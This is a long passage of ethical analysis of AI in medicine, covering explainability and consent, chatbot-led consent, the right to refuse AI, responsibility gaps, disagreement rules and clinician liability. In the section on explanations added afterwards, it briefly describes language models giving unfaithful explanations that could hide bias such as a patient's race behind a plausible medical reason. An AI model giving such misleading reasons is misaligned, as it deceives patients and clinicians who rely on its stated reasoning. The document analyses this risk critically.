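Explaining a recommendation can mean explaining how the model works, how it produced a specific output, or why the treatment suits the patient. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* distinguishes the first two.

| Question | A possible answer for the woman with atrial fibrillation | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system work? | It compares her record with patterns in the records of past patients | Whoever tests and approves the system |
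| Why did it give this output? | Her age and heart rhythm counted most, and her record lists no painkillers | The physician, and the patient if she can correct a fact |
| Why does this treatment suit her? | It would lower her risk of stroke by more than it raises her risk of serious bleeding | The patient, always |

In her case, the physician can answer the last question without the software, because the physician knows what anticoagulants do, what the patient's risks are and what she fears most. It makes little difference to her consent that nobody can explain how the software reached the same conclusion. It would also make little difference if the physician had first thought of the drug because of a dream.

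The case of "cluster 4", the hypothetical group of patients who have more strokes for no known reason, is harder. Suppose that 6 in 100 members have a stroke each year, and that a trial in this group found that an anticoagulant prevents two-thirds of those strokes. A physician who cannot explain why a patient belongs to the group can still tell her that treating 100 people like her would prevent about four strokes a year, that some of them would have a serious bleed, and that nobody knows what the members have in common. She could then weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, so her consent would be valid.

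Without the trial, the physician would know that the patient is at high risk but not that the drug lowers that risk. The patient could still agree to try the drug, but only if she knew that its benefit was a guess. If nobody had tested the software either, the physician could tell her only that a computer had suggested the drug. Her consent would then be invalid for lack of evidence, as it would be if a physician had suggested the drug on an untested hunch.

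Even if the calculation is opaque, a clinic can show the patient a list of the facts that went into the system so that she can correct them. If she sees that the software assumed she takes no painkillers, for example, she can mention that she takes ibuprofen.

The argument from opacity therefore uses "reasons" in two senses. Premise 2 is true if the word means what makes a treatment a good choice for the patient, while premise 3 is true if it means the steps that led the software to its output. No single sense makes both premises true in general, so the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion does hold when the software's output is the only support for the treatment and nobody has shown that such outputs are reliable.

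### Explanations added afterwards

Developers often try to answer the middle question with a second program that explains the first. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Other methods estimate how much each fact about a patient raised or lowered the prediction. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends these methods against critics who consider them worse than no explanation.

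Critics mainly object that such explanations only approximate what the system did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that completely matched the original model would make that model unnecessary. One study obtained reassuring explanations for untrained models. In another, explanations without content earned about as much trust as real ones. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

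Hatherley and colleagues answer that an approximation can still be useful. In a study by Julian Senoner and others, radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the software's output alone. They more often followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how changing the input would change a system's output. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgement, and colleagues rely on them anyway.

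The X-ray result matters more than the comparison with people. A physician's reconstructed reasons can also be false, but colleagues can question them, whereas a saliency map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network's output. The benefit of explanations also depends on the setting. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. The X-ray study supports using saliency maps to help clinicians catch errors. It did not test whether patients understood their options better, and a saliency map would not tell them whether to have an operation.

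Language models raise the problem in a new form because anyone can ask one why it made a recommendation and receive a fluent answer. That answer is more generated text, not a record of the calculation that produced the recommendation. It may be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are not the ones that shaped the output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the supposedly independent AI analysis often echoed the physicians' answers.

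An unfaithful explanation can still contain good reasons. If a model writes that an anticoagulant suits the woman because of her age and heart rhythm, her physician can check both facts and look up the guideline, even if the model reached its recommendation some other way. Consent depends more on whether the stated reasons are true and sufficient than on whether they describe the model's workings. Faithfulness matters a great deal for finding hidden bias, because a model influenced by a patient's race could give a plausible medical reason instead.

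Someone able to judge an AI's explanation has to check it. In the study by Teng and colleagues, misleading AI explanations led students astray. Most patients know less medicine than those students, so a persuasive explanation from an unsupervised chatbot is weak protection for them.

### Consent conversations led by machines

A machine could also conduct the consent conversation. It has clear advantages in giving information, because it can explain a word as often as the patient needs, in the patient's own language and at any hour. Decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that set out the options with their probabilities, already improve patients' knowledge, as randomised trials in breast cancer have confirmed.

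*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) cites those trials but warns against treating a general-purpose chatbot as a decision aid. A validated aid covers a defined group of patients, presents balanced options and shows where its figures come from, and a chatbot is not guaranteed to do any of these things. In tests the paper cites, physicians who tried to provoke bad answers judged 21.6% to 43.2% of responses problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the model, though newer models may do better.

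Accurate answers would not solve the whole problem. Sidiropoulou and colleagues imagine a woman with a small breast cancer who is convinced that mastectomy is the safest choice because a chatbot told her that removing the breast gives the most protection. For suitable patients with early cancer, long-term trials found that mastectomy brought no better survival than a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy. She has an explanation that is easy to understand, but her consent would still rest on a mistake. The surgeon could make things worse by accepting her choice without asking about it, or by dismissing it as irrational when she may have other good reasons for it.

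One proposal is that clinicians ask, without reproach, whether the patient has consulted an AI. If she has, the clinician finds out what she understood from it and what she did next, and checks that understanding against her own case. The proposal is untested, but it takes only a few minutes, and about a third of the American adults in a 2025 survey had used a language model for a health question.

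Their deeper objection is that consent is a relationship as well as a transfer of information. In their view, AI cannot assess a patient's capacity to decide, notice that someone is pressuring her, respond to unspoken doubt or take responsibility for the recommendation. Parts of this list may soon be outdated, since a system could ask questions that test understanding, and a video system might pick up hesitation in a voice or face. Pressure is harder to detect, because the conversation may look normal even if a patient's son is holding the phone and typing her answers.

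Physicians miss these things too, especially when they collect a signature minutes before an operation. A good machine conversation should therefore be compared with the consent process patients now go through, and a trial would have to measure more than satisfaction. It could test what patients know a week later, whether their choice fits what they said mattered to them, and how often each method fails to detect that a patient is confused or under pressure.

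*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests a short routine that a person or a machine could follow. The patient hears one sentence about the AI's role, gets a half-minute summary of its purpose and limits, and can open a longer explanation. She then says in her own words what the AI adds and where it falls short. This method, called teach-back, gives better evidence of understanding than a ticked box, but a patient can repeat a sentence without understanding it. It would be better to ask the woman on an anticoagulant what she would do if she noticed signs of bleeding.

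For any treatment that could do serious harm, it would be sensible for the machine to inform the patient and test her understanding before a clinician talks with her. The clinician could then spend the time on her doubts instead of on definitions. For a mild skin cream, talking with the machine may be enough, as long as the patient can easily stop and ask for a person. An app that prescribes without a physician also obtains consent without one, so the range of drugs it may prescribe should be limited by how dangerous they are.

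### Refusing the machine

*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that under British law, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is much less clear whether a patient who is not satisfied with any explanation can refuse the software and still be treated. Professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run, and it is uncertain whether a patient could stop a laboratory from using AI to read her slides.

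In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the philosophers Ploug and Holm (2023) discuss a patient's right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though the physicians could still use equipment that contains AI. Patients might want this because they fear bias, or because talking with a physician helps them work out what they want. Ploug and Holm think the best justification is political. The right would let patients act on their concerns about what AI will do to society, as long as those concerns are rational and the patients could defend them publicly.

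That condition is awkward because hospitals do not ask Jehovah's Witnesses to show that refusing blood is rational, and a clinic would be poorly qualified to judge patients' politics. If the right exists, respect for people's different ways of living is a better basis for it.

Ploug and Holm themselves see three weaknesses in such a right. It lets a patient avoid a faulty system but not correct its error. It also makes her give up the system's benefits, and as those benefits grow, more people will waive the right to get them. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to provide and which could come from another, independent AI. In an emergency, a second system might provide this opinion when there is no time to find another physician.

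A second AI could catch a misread scan if it does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is hard to rule out when both learned from similar data. It would be no better at finding the ibuprofen if it received the same incomplete record, and it would not help a patient who objects to AI as such. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports a later call, led by Ploug, for a second opinion along with rights to an explanation and to give or withdraw consent.

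Patients in the European Union already have a narrower right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. Van Kolfschooten explains that Article 22 also allows patients to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are separate, so a patient who asks for human intervention has not yet asked for a different result, and nothing requires the human or the software to act on the patient's view.

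The article covers only solely automated decisions, so it applies to an app that prescribes by itself but not to a physician who genuinely reviews the software's proposal. Approval after a glance falls somewhere between these cases, and the patient may have no way of knowing how long the physician spent on the review. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that would add a right to meaningful human contact.

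### What refusal costs, and who pays

The main objections to a right to refuse AI are that refusal costs too much and leads to worse care. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) separate two claims a patient might make. The negative claim is that a company should not receive the patient's data, or that an AI system should not decide about the patient. The positive claim is that the patient should be given the staff and time needed for treatment without it. Temsah and colleagues consider the negative claim much stronger, because the positive one uses resources that other patients need. This parallels the rule that patients may refuse treatment but not demand it.

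The two claims often arise together, since someone has to do the work that the software would have done. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI reduced the reading work by 44%, from, say, 100 units to 56. If one woman in ten insisted on two radiologists without AI, the total would rise to roughly 60 units, and the service would still save about 40 units instead of 44. As long as few people refuse and the radiologists are still available, the extra work is a weak reason to forbid refusal.

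Perhaps few patients would refuse AI outright. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, the Belgian study, reports that 9.8% of 51 patients were unwilling to use AI tools for their diagnosis, while 45.1% were willing and 45.1% were uncertain. Among the unwilling or uncertain, the most common strong concern was losing human contact. The group was small and the tool was hypothetical, but the result suggests that a clinic could satisfy many doubters by giving them time with a physician who also uses the software.

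If a woman in Sweden refused AI, screening would be somewhat less likely to find her cancer if she had one. Competent adults are allowed to take larger risks than that when they refuse treatment. Her physician should tell her the figures and then respect her decision. The physician would have better grounds to insist on the software if working without it meant giving her useless or clearly harmful treatment, or if her refusal took care away from someone else.

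Some refusals also make medical sense. Temsah and colleagues point out that a patient whose group was scarce in a system's training data may have good reason to doubt that the system works for people like her. They advise clinicians to ask what exactly the patient objects to, since the same software may summarise her notes, search the literature and suggest diagnoses. A patient worried about her data leaving the hospital may object to only some of these uses.

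### When nobody else is available

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* maintains that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and that a clinician must be able to examine, intervene in and reverse the decision, not merely be present. One respondent to a survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* similarly said that without an equal alternative, "it's not really a right that can be enacted". Another asked what would happen if AI reports on scans became normal and humans lost the skill or were no longer available.

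A health service that promises a human alternative therefore has to keep its radiologists in practice at reading scans without AI. Scans from patients who refuse AI would give them regular practice. But one patient in ten may not be enough to maintain every radiologist's skill, and it would be unfair to assign those patients the radiologists most out of practice.

Patients have the least choice where physicians were already scarce. The Council of Europe warns that regions with poor access to care may become the testing ground for AI, and that their patients may gain chatbots while still having little access to people. In Utah, a patient who distrusts the prescription-renewal software can book a visit, but she may be using the software because she could not get an appointment before her tablets ran out. Her consent has some value, since the software may be better than going without the drug,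 but it is poor evidence that she would have chosen the software over a physician.

An alternative to automated diagnosis does not always require a physician. In the Tanzanian tuberculosis programmes, if a man refuses to let software read his X-ray, a clinic without a radiologist could send him straight for the next test. He would keep his chance of a diagnosis, though the programme would pay for some tests that using the software would have avoided.

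## Who is morally responsible when an automated decision causes harm

Automated diagnosis will sometimes harm patients, including those who freely agreed to it. Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest scan for a persistent cough. Software classifies the scan as clear, and a radiologist with dozens of scans waiting approves the result after twenty seconds. Fourteen months later the man has advanced lung cancer, and a second look at the old scan shows a small tumour that surgeons could probably have removed at the time.

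The man will want an explanation, and he may also want to know who is to blame. The two usual conditions for moral responsibility are control and knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) explains that lacking either one excuses a person only if the lack is not their own fault.

### Who had control and who knew

The radiologist had some control, having been able to study the images for longer or refuse to approve the result. The radiologist also knew that the software misses some cancers, and not knowing that it had missed this one is a poor excuse for someone who hardly looked. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that keeps people ignorant in a way they are to blame for, and approving a scan after twenty seconds seems to be one. If the tumour was so faint that a careful reader would also have missed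 it, the radiologist was just as careless, but the carelessness did not change what happened to the patient.

A tight schedule also reduces the radiologist's blame for any single scan, though less so if the radiologist never complained about it. If a careful reading takes nine minutes and the hospital allows three minutes per scan, the radiologist can read at most one scan in three carefully. The radiologist can choose which scans to hurry, but can avoid hurrying only by making patients wait or refusing to work that way.

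*When Doctors and AI Interact*, by Mario Verdicchio and Andrea Perin, proposes a test for when a physician may rely on software. Under their "principle of confidence", people working together, as in an operation, may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly until there are clear signs otherwise. A physician could likewise trust certified software, unless it is being used for an unapproved purpose or there are specific and serious reasons to doubt it. But Verdicchio and Perin think it is imprudent to trust the software in this way if it is a black box. The physician should then make the diagnosis independently. The radiologist did not do this, and perhaps had no time to.

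The developer chose the training data and the tests, and decided how suspicious a spot must look before the software reports it. The developer knew roughly how often the software misses cancers, but could not know whether it would miss this man's. Every test misses some cancers, so the developer is not blameworthy just for selling an imperfect one, but would be if it hid that the software does badly on small tumours.

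Several companies may divide the developer's share of responsibility. Verdicchio and Perin list possible causes of a missed diagnosis: the scanner may malfunction, the image-processing software may hide the abnormality, or the training data may have lacked the disease's pattern. A feature that highlights one part of the scan to help the physician can also lead them to overlook a cancer in another. Nobody can fairly blame a particular company without knowing which of these things happened, and with a black box it may be impossible to find out.

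The hospital's managers chose the software, set the schedule and could see how many scans each radiologist approved in a day. They could foresee that many approvals would be rushed, and they could have hired more staff or sent fewer scans through. In this case they meet both conditions more clearly than anyone else. If they had no money for more radiologists, they have a better excuse for the rushing, but not for presenting a twenty-second check as a proper reading.

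The patient had almost no control and very little knowledge. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, point out that patients, as non-experts, are poorly placed to judge an algorithm or its data. If someone told the patient to come back if his cough continued, and he did not, he is partly responsible for the delay. His consent to the software did not cover a careless check, so it does not make him responsible for the missed tumour.

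That leaves the software, which in a sense made the first mistake. Verdicchio and Perin argue that a moral agent must be aware of its decisions as its own, and that AI systems have no such awareness. Blaming the software would also serve no purpose, since nobody would regard the harm as the software's own doing. The hospital can switch the software off or have it retrained, but this would be done to prevent further harm, not to punish the software. Some philosophers accept artificial moral agents, but treating the software as one would not help the man and might give everyone else an excuse to avoid responsibility.

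### How a responsibility gap could arise

The rushed case has no responsibility gap, because several people are at fault. A gap is more plausible if everyone acted reasonably. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the argument for such gaps in 2004, and Lang and colleagues reduce it to roughly these steps:

1. Systems that learn for themselves are very difficult, and sometimes impossible, for people to control and predict.
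2. A person is morally responsible for what such a system does only if people can control and predict it well enough.
3. So when they cannot, no person is responsible for what the system does.

The argument needs some adjustment for medicine because it concerns machines that keep learning during use, whereas much diagnostic software stays fixed after approval. In medicine, the difficulty comes more from opacity. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* contrasts black boxes with ordinary care, in which professionals ideally believe that their advice will help the patient and can explain why. Professionals who cannot explain a system's output find it hard to take responsibility for it.

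Lang and colleagues illustrate the gap with the "deferential radiologist", who examines the image properly and suspects cancer. The software is more accurate than the radiologist and may have been right when they disagreed before. It classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence, so the radiologist does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient later dies of the cancer. Without the software, the radiologist would have acted on the suspicion.

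Blame seems due when a physician sets aside a correct diagnosis and follows an automated system's wrong one. Yet the physician acts reasonably in deferring to a system that is more accurate overall, the developer has built a good product, and the hospital has good reason to buy it.

The second step of Matthias's argument is too strong. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for the bite. Likewise, a hospital that knows its software misses one cancer in ten is responsible for taking that risk, even if it cannot predict which cancers the software will miss. At most, the responsibility gap covers harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and in those cases it is less obvious that anyone deserves blame.

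### Whether existing practices are enough

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard stresses that "responsibility" has several meanings, according to Sand and colleagues' summary. One of them is answerability, and people can still find someone answerable by looking at the humans who interact with the technology. The man with lung cancer needs no new theory of responsibility to ask the radiologist why the check took only twenty seconds, the managers why they allowed so little time, and the developer how it tested the software on small tumours.

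Other critics of the responsibility gap appeal to professional standards. If software is well tested, improves results and has become the accepted standard of care, a physician who follows it does nothing wrong, even if a patient is harmed. Lang and colleagues compare this to a factory whose customer accepts that 2.5% of its goods will be defective. They object that these critics assume meeting the standard is morally enough.

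Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task stay responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist who deferred to the automated diagnosis did more than delegate, because the radiologist weighed two opinions before deciding what to do. Since the work was shared, they argue, it would be strange to place the whole blame on one party.

Tigard's reply deals well with the rushed case, where the answers would reveal who was at fault. In the deferential case, everyone could give a good answer even though the patient died. It may be right to blame no one then. When a patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to a properly prescribed drug, people usually call it a tragedy and do not look for a culprit. But no one could explain why the software classified this tumour as benign, and the patient's family may find that hard to accept.

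### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Lang and colleagues believe that gaps exist and that people should fill them voluntarily. They adapt an idea from the philosopher John Danaher, who calls it "responsibilisation": people accept responsibility for a hard choice instead of passing it on. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* describes their version as a collectivist one, because it divides the responsibility among several parties. They distinguish four gaps:

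| Gap | What someone would have to do for the man with cancer | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee which scans the software will misread, and prevent the harm | Developers |
| Explanatory | Tell him why the software read his scan as clear | Hospital and clinicians |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for the harm and help to make up for it | Hospital and clinicians |
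| Corrective | Stop the same mistake from happening again | Developers |

The deferential radiologist would apologise to the patient or the family and tell them that relying on technology that rarely errs had led to grave harm. The hospital might help cover the family's losses even if it did not regard the error as malpractice. The developer would use the case to improve the software. Lang and colleagues cite Maximilian Kiener's argument that people can take on responsibility by saying so, as when someone ends a dispute by saying "it was my fault".

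This asks people to accept responsibility for something they are not to blame for, which would usually go beyond duty. Lang and colleagues apply the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's concept of "forced supererogation", in which a person must choose between an especially praiseworthy act and one that is wrong but not blameworthy. They argue that refusing to take responsibility is wrong, partly because everyone involved chose to make or use a system they knew was opaque, and foresaw that it would make some errors, even though they did not intend them.

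A physician might fear that an apology will invite a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that physicians who use more accurate tools should make fewer errors overall and so face less liability. This is reassuring for the profession but does little to protect an individual physician who apologises. Lang and colleagues also consider the objection that it is unfair to oblige radiologists to defer to a more accurate system and then hold them responsible for its errors. They reply that sharing the responsibility keeps each person's part small.

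A company could decline its part, and the proposal assumes it would not be to blame for declining, so patients would depend on its goodwill. The reason for taking part is the knowing choice of an opaque system. If that choice is serious enough to make refusal wrong, it looks like an ordinary ground for responsibility, and there may be no gap to fill. Otherwise, it is unclear why refusing would be wrong. The proposal is more convincing as a description of how decent people and companies behave after an accident than as a solution to the philosophical problem.

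### Duties before the harm

Sand and colleagues think that the debate pays too much attention to blame, which comes only after the damage. They emphasise forward-looking responsibility and want physicians to learn six things before using diagnostic AI:

- to tell patients how uncertain its results are
- to judge whether an output is plausible, given the input
- to know what data the system uses and how good they are
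- to notice when their own skills decline
- to understand which task the system was built for
- to watch whether its accuracy changes over time

The duty to know what the system is designed to detect could have helped the man with the cough. Software that looks for one disease typically cannot detect others, so a "clear" result may mean only that it found no pneumonia. A radiologist who knew this would have searched for tumours. Sand and colleagues note that the professional standards they examined for radiology trainees included none of these technical skills. Teaching them would help future patients more than deciding who was to blame in this case.

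Most of these duties take time, however, and the radiologist in the rushed case had none. Lang and colleagues rely on the principle that people have a duty only if they can fulfil it. A hospital that allows three minutes per scan cannot reasonably expect the radiologist to both assess the data and monitor the system, so some of these duties must fall on the hospital.

Duties to prepare also do not replace blame. If the radiologist skipped the training, or the hospital ignored signs that accuracy was falling, that gives the man a reason to blame them. If they fulfilled every duty and the software still missed his tumour, those duties do not determine who owes him an answer.

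### When the physician and the machine disagree

The deferential radiologist had to decide what to do about a disagreement. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician first makes a diagnosis, and the software then gives its own. If the two agree, the physician may proceed. If the software contradicts the physician, another physician must give an opinion.

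Kempt and Nagel's reason is that the software, unlike a colleague, cannot exchange reasons with the physician. They compare it to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the physician should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

Having a second physician settle disagreements between the first physician and the software can produce more correct diagnoses than always following the software, even when the software is right more often than either physician. Suppose each physician is right about 80% of scans and the software about 90%, the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 scans, the first physician and the software will agree on 740 and both be right on 720 of those. They will disagree on 260, where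 the software is right 180 times and the physician 80 times. The second physician will settle 208 of these disagreements correctly, bringing the total to 928 correct answers, compared with 900 from always following the software.

So the rule can beat a machine that is more accurate than the physicians, but only within limits:

| Software's accuracy | Second physician's mistakes | Correct if the software always decides | Correct under the rule |
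|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Unrelated to the first physician's | 900 | 928 |
| 95% | Unrelated to the first physician's | 950 | 944 |
| 90% | Often the same as the first physician's | 900 | 882 |

The last row is for a second physician who corrects only half of the first physician's 180 mistakes and confirms 72 of the 80 right answers. This case is probably more realistic than one in which the two physicians' mistakes are unrelated, because a scan that misleads one radiologist is likely to mislead another.

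Kempt and Nagel anticipate the argument from accuracy. They reply that always following the software would end the disagreement without resolving it, and that nobody would be responsible for mistakes if physicians stopped making diagnoses themselves. That is a real drawback, but their rule has drawbacks too. With software that is right 95% of the time, the rule requires 230 extra readings per 1,000 scans and still produces six more wrong answers. Patients could reasonably ask what they gain from this. Kempt and Nagel drop the rule where no physician is available, because the need for any diagnosis then outweighs the concern about responsibility.

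The table also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse could order a further test whenever either the physician or the software flags a possible cancer. That policy would have led to a biopsy in the deferential case, but it would also cause more needless biopsies for other people.

Justia Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* (2021) points out that a colleague is not always available and may be biased for or against the machine. It suggests testing such systems in clinical trials until there is good evidence that they help patients. That evidence would give physicians a sound reason to accept a result they cannot explain. A physician who rejected the result would then need a solid justification, such as that the patient's values favour another treatment.

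### When they agree and are both wrong

Kempt and Nagel's rule would not have helped the man with the cough, because the radiologist and the software agreed. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician and a program can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and the physician cannot tell which if the program is opaque. They conclude that if disagreement calls for another physician, agreement should too. Every case would then need two physicians, and the software would save no time.

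This is too strong if the two opinions are independent. In the first example, the physician and the software were right in 720 of the 740 cases where they agreed, or about 97%. Agreement between independent readers is therefore good evidence even if one of them cannot give reasons.

The radiologist's opinion was not independent, because the radiologist saw the software's answer first and spent twenty seconds on the scan. Kempt and Nagel recognise in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, their summary of the rule, that physicians may be tempted to look at the machine's diagnosis and then fit their own to it. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. Such software would at least have forced the radiologist to look at the scan, but not to look at it for long.

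Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call it "false confirmation" when the physician and the AI agree and are both wrong. The agreement makes the physician more confident in the mistake. They also doubt that every disagreement must be settled in favor of either the physician or the AI. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has kidney disease and has bled before. Hypothetical software recommends a full course of an anticoagulant, while the physician prefers only to monitor the patient.

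They argue that the physician should ask where the disagreement comes from. The software may lack information, such as the patient's fear of another bleed, or it may give a clot more weight than a bleed. The physician might then settle on a shorter course of the drug, an option neither had proposed. A second physician might only add another opinion while the patient needs treatment quickly.

The same approach would have let the deferential radiologist order another scan in three months to see whether the tumour had grown, which would have been better than choosing between a biopsy and no follow-up. This makes the responsibility gap look smaller, since a physician who ignores an easy way of testing a serious suspicion has not done everything reasonable. The approach is harder to use when many scans are waiting. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements,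 so a busy hospital would still have to write its own.

### Four arguments against removing the physician

If physicians sometimes make a good system's answers worse, a hospital might prefer to let the software decide alone. Verdicchio and Perin oppose this, but they reject two of the four arguments they consider against it. One is that software learns from data that people have labelled imperfectly. They reply that some systems already seem more accurate than trained professionals. The other is that medicine needs human intuition and creativity, as when physicians in northern Italy found some of the first COVID-19 cases in early 2020 by departing from the guidelines. Verdicchio and Perin reply that software can also produce surprising results, such as AlphaGo's unexpected move against a champion of the board game Go in 2016.

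They accept the other two arguments, that attackers can manipulate AI systems and that opaque systems conflict with the patient's right to an explanation. Neither clearly justifies requiring a physician in every case. Attackers can also tamper with software that advises a physician, and a physician who approves a scan after twenty seconds is unlikely to notice. The right to an explanation matters a great deal when a patient must choose a treatment, but a physician who did not study the scan can explain little more about the reading than the software can.

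Verdicchio and Perin argue more generally that humans must answer for what software does. This holds even without a physician in each case, because people choose the system, test it and decide where to use it. But full automation removes the person patients would naturally ask, so it would have to come with a clear statement of who answers instead.

### The person nearest the error

When a partly automated system fails, people tend to blame its operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers.

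In the case of the missed tumour, the report names the radiologist but not the managers who set the schedule or the engineers who chose the training data. An inquiry that considers only who approved the scan will therefore find one person at fault and may leave the schedule unchanged.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal version of the problem. A clinician can absorb the legal consequences of a system's advice despite having had little part in producing it, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The paper compares this with Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions disengaged less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably still be liable in a country such as the United Kingdom. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust,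 declares his own potential liability as a competing interest.

Clinicians may risk blame whether they follow AI advice or reject it. According to Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck*, Medical Protection, which protects doctors and other healthcare professionals, warns that clinicians could face allegations of negligence if they reject good AI advice and could become the liability sink if they follow bad advice. Medical Protection campaigns for its members, but the case of the deferential radiologist shows that the problem is real. If the radiologist had insisted on a biopsy that caused a serious complication, and the tumour had been benign, people would have asked why the radiologist ignored the better system.

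Clinicians face more than legal consequences when a patient is harmed. Lawton and colleagues call them "second victims" of medical accidents, because they often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and some suffer depression, anxiety or worse. Learning from the mistake usually helps them cope, but if nobody can explain why diagnostic software missed a tumour, the radiologist may learn only to distrust the software.

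Patients and physicians both contribute to this concentration of blame. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable human to make the decision, and physicians said they remain accountable even when they do not fully control how the software works. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly holds the treating clinician responsible unless the technology had a fault the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered. These attitudes reflect well on physicians, but a hospital can exploit them to avoid questions about its schedule.

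The 2026 conference abstract *Meaningful Responsibilisation* warns against making scapegoats of medical staff and sets two conditions for holding physicians responsible: expertise and a professional role. The radiologist meets both, so it seems necessary to add a third condition, that physicians have a real opportunity to use their expertise. Funer and Wiesing make a similar point when they warn against systems that depend on physicians for a review beyond their capabilities.

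Lawton and colleagues propose redesigning the software so that the clinician and patient decide on treatment together. For example, a system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin. The researchers argue that clinicians can more comfortably accept liability for a decision they understand and have made themselves. For scans, the software could mark suspicious areas and leave the conclusion to the radiologist.

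A better design, however, does not give the radiologist more time. If the hospital wants the radiologist to answer for each reading, it has to allow the nine minutes that a careful reading takes. If it allows only three, its managers should answer for most of what the radiologist misses in a hurry.

### Owning the risk of a decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School give a more positive account of the physician's role. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October 2026 commentary. They accept that AI can already match or exceed physicians at diagnosis from written cases and health records, and expect it to keep improving. But they argue that the decision about what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should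 take.

Guidelines and trials often do not fit patients who have several diseases, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. Good physicians therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and someone must take responsibility for doing so. According to Parsons and Rodman, the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty. They add that this ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome.

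They think having a stake in the outcome changes the decision. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

High-volume approval fails this test. The radiologist who approved the man's scan after twenty seconds had a stake in the result, because a missed cancer could bring a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, but had hardly reasoned about the scan. The same is true of the clinician whose name appears on the Utah app's acne prescriptions but who has not seen the patients. On Parsons and Rodman's account, neither of them really owns the risk. Anyone who cites the commentary in favour of human oversight also has to accept that it implies a limit on workload, since a physician can reason about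 only so many decisions in a day.

Having a stake in a decision does not always improve it. A physician who fears blame for missing a cancer more than blame for a needless biopsy may order too many biopsies. The relationship with the patient is a better motive than fear, but radiologists often do not meet their patients. Companies also have something to lose, even if their software does not, and a court or regulator can increase that stake.

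Some would object more fundamentally that patients need good results more than they need someone to blame. Suppose that out of every 100 cancers, radiologists who read every scan carefully and take responsibility for their readings would miss 20, while software working alone would miss 12. Relying on the radiologists would give the 20 patients with missed cancers someone to hold responsible, but the software would find eight more cancers. Most patients choosing in advance would surely prefer the better chance of a correct diagnosis, provided they could still get an explanation and compensation if the diagnosis was wrong.

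Accountability can also improve results. A person who has to explain a missed cancer has a reason to find out why it happened, and patients may be more willing to report problems if someone will listen. Comparing error rates at a single point in time doesn't capture these benefits. But they depend on someone having the time and power to investigate, and the hurried radiologist had neither.

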